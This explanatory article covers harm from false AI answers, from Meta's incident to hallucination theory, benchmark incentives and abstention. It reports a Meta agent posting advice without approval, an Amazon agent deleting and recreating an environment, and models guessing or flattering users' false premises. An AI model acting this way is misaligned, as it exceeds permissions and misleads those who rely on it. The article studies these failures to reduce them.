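# Harm from wrong information given by AI systems, and how their claims are checked

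## How can an AI system that only gives advice cause harm?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many search summaries, give some false answers to questions. A person who believes a false answer may cause harm by acting on it, for example by taking the wrong medicine or changing a setting on a company's servers. Because a person takes the action, this differs from harm caused by AI systems that delete files or move money by themselves. It also differs from the use of AI to deceive others on purpose, since nobody involved needs to intend anything bad.

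### The incident at Meta

In March 2026, Meta had a security incident that began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal company forum. A software engineer gave the question to an in-house *agent*, an AI system that can act by itself using tools, for example to search, post or run code. The agent analysed the question and posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which first reported the story from internal messages and an incident report. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

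According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. This set off a chain of effects that gave engineers unauthorized access to systems holding company and user data. The access lasted almost two hours.

Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", but sources disagree on whether that is its highest or second-highest rating. Second-highest is better supported. The Verge, which had a statement from Meta's spokesperson, describes it that way, as do The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which both draw on The Information's report. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, calls it the highest risk rating. It may have confused Meta's scale with another company's, since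 Sev 1 is the top rating at Amazon, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that no user data was mishandled. Clayton said the agent took no technical action beyond posting an answer, and that a human could have posted the same bad answer. According to Clayton, the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot, as the employee's own reply in the thread showed. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

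Most of this is fair. Engadget cites a source who saw no evidence that anybody used the access or made the data public, though it adds that this may have been luck. It also reports that Meta's internal review found further problems that contributed to the breach, which it does not specify, so the bad advice was one of several causes. Neither The Verge nor Engadget describes the advice itself, so readers cannot judge how easily a competent engineer would have noticed that it was wrong. The Verge does dispute the comparison with a human colleague, because a person might have tested the fix further before sharing it.

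The agent's only action was to post its answer without approval, which breached procedure but did not itself open a database. The damage occurred because the answer was false and a person with sufficient access acted on it. Headlines about a "rogue" agent emphasize the unapproved post, but the result could have been the same if the agent had shown its answer privately and the engineer had then pasted it into the forum. Following the approval step could also have led to a better result, because another person would have seen the answer before it was posted. By contrast, Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, itself decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on in December 2025, according to a newspaper report relayed by The Decoder. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for the outage that followed.

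Companies can limit what a program does by restricting its permissions, but this does little to prevent the kind of harm seen in the Meta case. Nik Kairinos, whose company sells an AI safety platform, told ITPro that the agent needed no special permissions to do this damage: "It just needed a human to trust its output." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right. Tighter permissions would have stopped the agent from posting, but not an engineer from following the same advice if it had arrived by another route.

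A similar case occurred earlier the same month, when Amazon's retail site had several outages within a week. Amazon says that in one of them an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It nevertheless describes the cause as user error unrelated to AI, and says that its systems let the error spread further than they should have. Roytburg reports that one of the week's outages locked shoppers out of checkout and lasted six hours, but Amazon has not said that this was the outage involving the bad advice. Both companies blame the person who acted. That is accurate as a description of the last step, but in each case a person with the right skills and access took that step partly because an AI system had given them false information.

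### From a false statement to damage

Such a statement is usually called a *hallucination*, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The word suggests that the model made the statement up. This often happens because a model that is uncertain may guess in the same confident tone it uses for correct answers. The Amazon tool, however, seems to have drawn on a company document, as in *retrieval*, where a system fetches documents for the model to answer from. The document was out of date, and a tool that accurately reports an outdated document can mislead readers just as one that makes up an answer can.

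This is also why *honesty*, which means saying what one believes, is a separate matter. An honest system can still be wrong. The engineer needed *factual reliability*, which is how dependably a system's statements are true, including whether it holds back when it does not know. Declining to answer or saying "I don't know" is called *abstention*. A related property is *calibration*, the agreement between the confidence a system states or implies and the actual share of its answers that are correct. When a calibrated assistant says it is 90% sure, it is right nine times in ten, so its user can decide which answers are worth checking.

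The second look is *verification*, which means checking a claim against something other than how plausible the answer sounds. A *claim* is a single statement that is either true or false, and one answer usually contains many. Verification needs some access to the *ground truth*, the correct answer as known independently of the model, so rereading the answer does not count. *Reliance* is letting an answer affect one's decision, and *overreliance* is doing so when the answer is wrong. By this definition, someone who checks with reasonable care but misses the error has overrelied just as much as someone who never checked.

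An AI system that only gives advice can cause harm in four steps: it makes a false statement, a person believes it, the belief changes a decision, and the decision does damage. At Meta, the system posted a false answer on a forum, an employee trusted it and carried out the steps it gave, and data was exposed for two hours. Usually at least one of the four steps doesn't happen, because the reader doubts the answer, never has occasion to use it, or uses it but can undo the result in a minute. The disclaimer on the Meta post was meant to prevent harm at the second step, belief. The employee could learn from it that a machine had written the post, but not that this answer was wrong, because the same label appears under every answer, right or wrong.

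*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how false information from AI systems can lead to harm. A system inadvertently produces or spreads incorrect or deceptive information, users form false beliefs, and people who make decisions based on those beliefs suffer physical, emotional or material harm. In late 2025, 272 experts rated this and 23 other kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They rated the severity of false information over the next five years at 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5, assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards. It ranked fifth, close behind the top three risks, which included weapons and cyberattacks and all scored 3.49.

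These numbers are opinions, and the ranking deserves little weight. Overreliance and unsafe use, listed separately from false information, ranked oddly low for severity, at twentieth, though it was eighth when the experts chose their top concerns. The two entries describe parts of one process, since an inadvertent false statement causes harm only if someone relies on it, and relying on a system causes harm through false belief only if the system is wrong. Rating them separately makes some sense if different people can fix them, but the process doesn't readily explain a gap of fifteen places in severity.

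Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the reporting of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, harm can count as caused by an AI system even when it results from a human decision. The test is whether the harm would have occurred without the system's failure, and the causation may be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment, harming the patient. The draft covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes harm due to unexpected errors by the system's users. Much of the question of liability therefore depends on what "unexpected" means, which a company in Meta's position would want to dispute.

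The same document borrows two terms from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI *incident* is an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm. An AI *hazard* is an event that is only potentially harmful, such as a system giving a wrong answer that nobody has acted on yet.

### How wrong answers differ

Most plainly, an AI system can cause harm by giving a harmful instruction that someone follows. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models over long periods, describes a participant who worked with laboratory frogs. A chatbot had advised treating the frogs with ethanol to make sure they were sterile, which would have killed them. The participant saw the problem, so the advice did no harm. People in the study distinguished output that merely failed, which made extra work for them, from output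 that could do damage if they followed it. They encountered hallucinations all the time and treated them as routine, but they considered harmful output different because asking the model again would not undo the damage.

False reassurance from an AI system can cause harm by leading people not to act. The European Commission's draft describes a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Such cases are probably harder to trace than those in which someone follows a bad instruction, because there is no unusual act to explain, only an illness found late.

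An answer can also cause harm by leaving out a warning. Suppose somebody asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach and gets a correct method, with no mention that bleach mixed with an ammonia-based cleaner gives off toxic gas. Every claim in the answer is true, so a fact-checker who went through it line by line would pass it. Medicine and other fields usually distinguish an *error of commission*, recommending something harmful, from an *error of omission*, leaving out something that was needed. The frog advice is clearly an error of commission, and the bleach answer is clearly an error of omission. False reassurance has features of both, because "you are low risk" is a false claim that takes the place of advice to get a test. Strictly speaking, an omission is not a hallucination, but it causes harm through the same chain, because the reader comes to believe wrongly that the answer is complete.

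A false statement about a third party can harm somebody outside the conversation. In another of the draft's examples, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable and the lender refuses the loan. That system isn't a chatbot, but a manager who asks a chatbot about a job applicant is in the same position as the lender. Meta could say that the engineer should have checked, but the loan applicant never saw the claim and so couldn't check it. The lender could have, but had little reason to, because it loses little by being wrong about one customer.

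Errors differ greatly in how much harm they do, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that in medical answers, an invented treatment directive, contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) or cue about urgency can be far more dangerous than a harmless factual slip, though a test of correctness counts each as one error. The paper proposes scoring answers by whether they contain language that could plausibly lead to harm if somebody acted on it, without judging whether they are correct. This avoids the need for a panel of doctors, who often disagree. But a correct instruction to go to hospital at once also counts as risk-bearing language, and a method that looks for dangerous words is likely to miss cases where a warning has been left out.

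The harm from wrong advice depends on the reader as much as on the text. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) lists the use case, the level of trust and the user's expertise among the factors. For example, the ethanol advice was harmless to somebody who knew about frogs.

### A simple model of expected harm

Standard risk management ranks risks by their likelihood-weighted impact; Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000 for this. Applied to advice, the idea gives a product of four factors:

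expected harm = N × p × q × c

N is the number of answers in some period, and p is the chance that an answer contains a consequential error, meaning one that would do harm if somebody acted on it. Given such an error, q is the chance that somebody acts on it without catching it first, and c is the average harm when that happens.

Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day (all numbers in this example are invented). Two per cent contain an error, and one in fifty of those errors is consequential. Then 99.96% of answers contain no consequential error, but the remaining 0.04% amount to 4,000 a day. If people act on one in ten of these without catching the error, the result is 400 harmful outcomes a day, or 146,000 a year. At an average of $200 each, they cost $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year.

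The same system looks very safe to any one user, because the chance that a given answer ends in harm is 1 in 25,000. Somebody who asks ten questions a day would expect one bad outcome in about seven years, and might well never connect it with the assistant. Almost everybody would therefore truthfully report that the system has always worked for them, which makes personal experience a poor guide to the total harm.

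The model also shows why better accuracy need not mean less harm. The table varies the example, with c fixed at $200.

| Invented scenario | Answers a day (N) | Consequential error (p) | Acted on uncaught (q) | Harmful outcomes a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 0.04% | 10% | 400 | $80,000 |
| Errors halve, use triples | 30 million | 0.02% | 10% | 600 | $120,000 |
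| Errors halve, users grow less careful | 10 million | 0.02% | 20% | 400 | $80,000 |
| Errors unchanged, checking improves | 10 million | 0.04% | 2% | 80 | $16,000 |

The way people's vigilance responds to accuracy has to be measured in experiments on trust, and the third row only shows why the results matter.

The value of q has to come from the wrong answers, because those are unlikely to be typical. For example, half the questions might be easy, with a consequential error in 0.01% of answers and users acting on 2% of those errors without catching them, while for the hard half the figures are 0.07% and 18%. The simple averages, 0.04% and 10%, suggest 400 harmful outcomes a day. The actual number in this example is 640, because the errors cluster where users are least able to spot them. That clustering is quite plausible, because people tend to ask about things they do not know.

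The average cost also doesn't show how harm is spread across cases. An average of $200 could mean that every case costs about $200, or that 399 cases in 400 cost $75 each and the last one costs $50,000, which is more than 60% of the total. If real harms are spread like the second example, a study of a few hundred ordinary errors will probably miss most of the harm. For a death or a leak of medical records, a dollar figure is at best a convention.

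An AI system can also repeat the same error to many people. *Rethinking Hallucinations* distinguishes questions on which a model gives varying answers from those on which it gives the same wrong answer however the user phrases the question. The expected number of errors may be equal in both cases, but in the second, everyone who asks gets the same false answer, and asking again will not expose it. This weakens Meta's remark that a human could have made the same mistake, because a colleague who gives bad advice on a forum gives it once, to the people who read that thread.

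Only some of the quantities needed to estimate this harm have been measured. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the AI start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested 4,326 Google searches. AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's results, were correct 91% of the time with the newer of two models. Google says the study has "serious holes". The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) applies the error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimates tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The figure would be about 51 million if every search produced an overview, so the true number depends on how often one appears. This estimate counts all errors, and doesn't show how many were consequential or how many people acted on them. Both shares could be very small for a search engine,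 where many questions are idle. The study also found that, with the newer model, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, so users who followed the links to check an answer would often have been unable to confirm it.

The formula measures only harm, so a system with a large expected harm can still leave people better off. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered correctly 45.7% of the time before they read an AI system's analysis and 57.5% afterwards, although some switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The fair comparison is with what people would have done otherwise, such as asking a colleague, searching the web or guessing. Even when people gain on average, those who abandon a right answer because of the system are seldom the ones who benefit.

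## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict text leads models to make false statements, and that the way developers score models afterwards rewards guessing. The paper opens with an example from November 2025, in which three popular chatbots answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three replied that it didn't know or asked for more context. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

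### Errors from learning to predict text

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers then adjust it in *post-training* to be more helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose a program has to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of its test pile consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys this inequality:

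error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

So a model that is bad at sorting true statements from false ones must also often generate false ones. When the sorter wrongly accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement at least twice as often as it appears in the test pile. The sorter wrongly rejects a true statement when the model gives it a probability below the cutoff. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, it generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in that text. Since false statements far outnumber true ones, most of the low-probability statements it generates will be false.

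The ratio of valid statements to possible errors is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that adjustment already.

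A person the training text never mentions is a good test of the inequality. A model with no information about the person spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The sorter therefore rejects every date, which is right for the false half of the pile and wrong for the true half, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364 in 365, is also 99.7%.

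Where a pattern exists, sorting is easy and the minimum error rate set by the inequality is low, which fits with models rarely misspelling words. Errors can also occur because a model is badly suited to a task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting single letters awkward.

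A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. Training to predict text also helps to explain the confident tone. As Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, people seldom begin a sentence about someone's birth date and then write that they have no idea, so a model trained on their sentences is unlikely to do so either.

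### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

For arbitrary facts like this, they prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once matters because it indicates how many the model never saw. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, so the ones it gets wrong need not be the same 20%.

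The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays to come up will belong to people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that gives dates for such people as often as real text does will get nearly all of those dates wrong. Capital cities each appear many times in the training text, so almost none appear only once. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

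The 20% is an approximation. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts three terms from that figure: the miscalibration term δ, a term for the number of wrong answers available (about half a percentage point for birthdays), and a term for the size of the training set, which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With 100 million examples, the last term is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 18% wrong. With one million examples, it is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also constructs, in its supplement, a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so a much higher minimum would need different assumptions.

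Those assumptions are strict. They require that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues accept that the last assumption is unrealistic, and expect even more errors without it.

The theorem about once-seen facts does not easily explain invented references, one of the best-known types of hallucination. Authors and publishers repeat references to books and articles in many places, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible, but it does not come from the theorem.

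Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of facts that appear once if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose. When Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, hallucination fell by up to 40%. Experiments on fine-tuned language models gave similar results. This is reasonably good support for the theory, but it comes from small controlled settings, and the paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who had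 proposed the theory.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training removes many of these errors, so pretraining alone cannot explain why a finished chatbot still guesses. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is.

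"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while an answer rated fair despite hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Ranking language models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, though it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from leaving questions unanswered rather than from having less knowledge.

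OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that developers select for guessing when they choose the data, designs and training methods that raise test scores. It acknowledges that a score does not by itself change a model. Developers quite likely do select for guessing in this way, but the paper does not document it at any company.

Training experiments give more direct evidence, because the researchers set the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earned a reward. The table shows averages over four benchmarks when the models had no documents to consult.

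| Model and reward | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Abstaining scores between right and wrong | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Abstaining scores between right and wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Rewarding only correct answers made both models almost stop abstaining, so they gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. When the models had documents to work from, the same reward increased errors in Qwen but reduced them in Llama. Still, the scoring rule can greatly change how much a model guesses.

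Penalizing errors during training can also push a model towards refusing everything, including questions it can answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering loses points on average, training lowers the model's tendency to answer in general. Once it hardly ever answers, it gets hardly any feedback that could reverse this. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse under fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Che and colleagues suggest training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers once the model is in use.

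### When a model should answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks charge for errors and state the charge in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs L points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better only when this is positive, which means when p × (1 + L) is greater than L. The rule is therefore to answer only if:

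p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Che and colleagues credit the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With no penalty for errors, any chance of being right justifies a guess. But a blind guess at a birthday no longer raises the expected score once a wrong answer loses 1/364 of a point, so even a tiny penalty would discourage the wildest guesses. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

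Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and errors earn nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues call a test with stated scoring an *open rubric* and one with unstated scoring a *closed rubric*.

The rule doesn't give a model an accurate value of p, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out. Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will still say false things. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 91% sure of each of 100 answers should give them all, and about nine will be wrong.

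### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change what developers prefer by putting the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from the second half of 2025. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave using a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the average score for ordinary answers, then the score with the method.

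| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

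Under ordinary accuracy scoring (the closed rubric with no penalty), the method lowered every model's score because it sometimes withheld a correct answer. A developer who judges methods by accuracy would reject it even though it reduces errors. With open rubrics, all four models scored higher with the method at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The case for stating the rule is weaker than this suggests. With a penalty of 1, the method also wins under the closed rubric, so the penalty alone can change the ranking. With no penalty, a different method wins under the open rubric. Abstaining gains nothing there, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of withholding one. Stating the rule did have some effect of its own, as GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 0.18 instead of 0.05 once the question mentioned the penalty.

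At penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero, even though the question stated the rule. A program that refused every question would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too often.

Smaller models seem to ignore the stakes almost completely. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. A model can therefore abstain often without weighing its chances of being right. Moon did not test the leading models, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful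 to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also describes models that keep answering under high penalties when abstaining would be better. Applying the threshold for them, using their stated confidence, could improve their scores on a very hard exam.

These results fit the idea that right-or-wrong tests have produced models that guess out of habit. They also suggest that stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question will not be enough to stop this unless developers train models to respond to the penalty.

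Neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA experiment shows how much hallucination comes from missing knowledge and how much from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming both causes without separating them by experiment. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this gap by measuring how strongly ten small and medium-sized models leaned towards answering or abstaining before the first word of the reply. The measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A model can therefore answer a question even when it carries a signal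 that the question has no answer. A system rewarded for guessing would be expected to do this, though the experiment does not show where the habit came from.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Much of the belief that hallucination is inevitable comes from a 2023 result by Kalai and Vempala, two of the same authors. They proved the lower bound for facts seen only once in training, in a simpler setting with no questions and no option to abstain. They write that the result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, although their title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," sounds as if it covers every chatbot. The result applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense, where the probability of generating a piece of information matches how often such information occurs in real text. Pretrained models roughly fit this description, but a finished assistant need not, because post-training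 can reduce hallucination by breaking the match. A model can also be calibrated in the usual sense, where confidence matches accuracy, without making things up, since it can decline to answer.

As OpenAI states, hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But a system that abstains on every question never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes. The important measure is therefore how many questions a system can still answer correctly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating hallucinations always makes a model somewhat less useful, even if it is well calibrated. For example, a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can only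 get its error rate below 20% by refusing every question.

Some researchers have tried to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, discusses a proof that for any language model there is some possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. Xu objects that the proof needs infinitely many inputs and counts "I don't know" as an error. Xu also discusses work by Suzuki and colleagues, who showed that enough good data and suitable methods can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This is possible because even infinitely many possible errors may be very rare in use.

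Xu nevertheless thinks hallucination is inevitable, because a useful system has to go beyond what it has seen, and no finite experience guarantees that it will do so correctly. A model that has learned that 1+1=2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1, even if it has never seen 1 doubled. If it abstained on everything new, it would be no more useful than a database.

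*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is a direct rebuttal of OpenAI. It argues that the transformer, the design behind today's main language models, produces coherent continuations of text, and that incentives change only how the resulting errors look on the surface. It recommends adding a component called a "licensing oracle", which comes from the same authors' earlier work. Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since they also hold that pretraining favours plausible text over correct text. But the claim that incentives are superficial is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which changing the reward cut one model's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% without any new component. Some wrong answers remained, and some right ones were lost.

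A language model will probably say some false things if it has to answer every question, but it could say far fewer if it is allowed to decline and can estimate its own chance of being right. How rare false statements should be depends on how many unanswered questions users will accept.

### Other causes of false answers

A model may accept a user's mistaken premise. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want to hear. Suppose a parent asks how much aspirin to give a six-year-old with a fever. The parent assumes that aspirin is suitable, but doctors generally advise against it for children because of a link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. A model may reply with a dose even if it would have given the right advice when asked directly whether children should take aspirin.

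Sycophancy probably also comes from what training rewards. Post-training often relies on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. But the remedy is different, because a model that has the right information needs to correct the user rather than abstain. Neutral quiz questions like those in SimpleQA would not reveal the problem. Some questions rest on a false premise and have no true answer, such as Kalai and Vempala's imagined prompt asking for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami".

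Other errors come from outdated knowledge. Xu gives the example of someone who learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, as it once was, and prefers not to call such mistakes hallucinations. Repetition in the training text protects a model from getting capitals wrong, but it can also reinforce outdated facts. If thousands of old pages state something that has since changed, the model is likely to state it confidently. The outdated wiki behind the bad advice at Amazon had a similar effect through retrieval rather than training.

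Models also misread material they are given. For example, a model's summary may include a figure that is not in the original document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, because one can check the summary against the document and discard it if it doesn't match.

Finally, real training text contains false statements. The theorem excludes them to show that errors would arise even without them. A model that has learned a popular myth from many pages may repeat it with high confidence. Asking it the same question twice, as in the SimpleQA experiment, would probably not expose the error.

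## How often are current models wrong?

The best-scoring model in late 2026 gives wrong answers to about 12% of hard factual questions when it cannot search the web. In most tests of chatbots on voting rules or the day's news, about 5% to 35% of answers are wrong, depending on the system, the language and the wording of the question. These figures aren't all comparable, because some studies count wrong claims, others count answers with at least one error, and some treat "I don't know" as a failure.

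### Three rates from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Unlike most benchmarks, it deducts points for wrong answers, so guessing doesn't automatically raise a model's score. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

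Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Another language model grades the replies. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried.

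The benchmark then gives three figures for each model:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it excludes every question the model got right.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, so the model got 12% wrong. On the remaining 9%, it declined to answer or was partly correct. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which gives 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact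 rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.) About seven in eight of the answers the model gives are right, so the hallucination rate should not be read as the share of its answers that are wrong.

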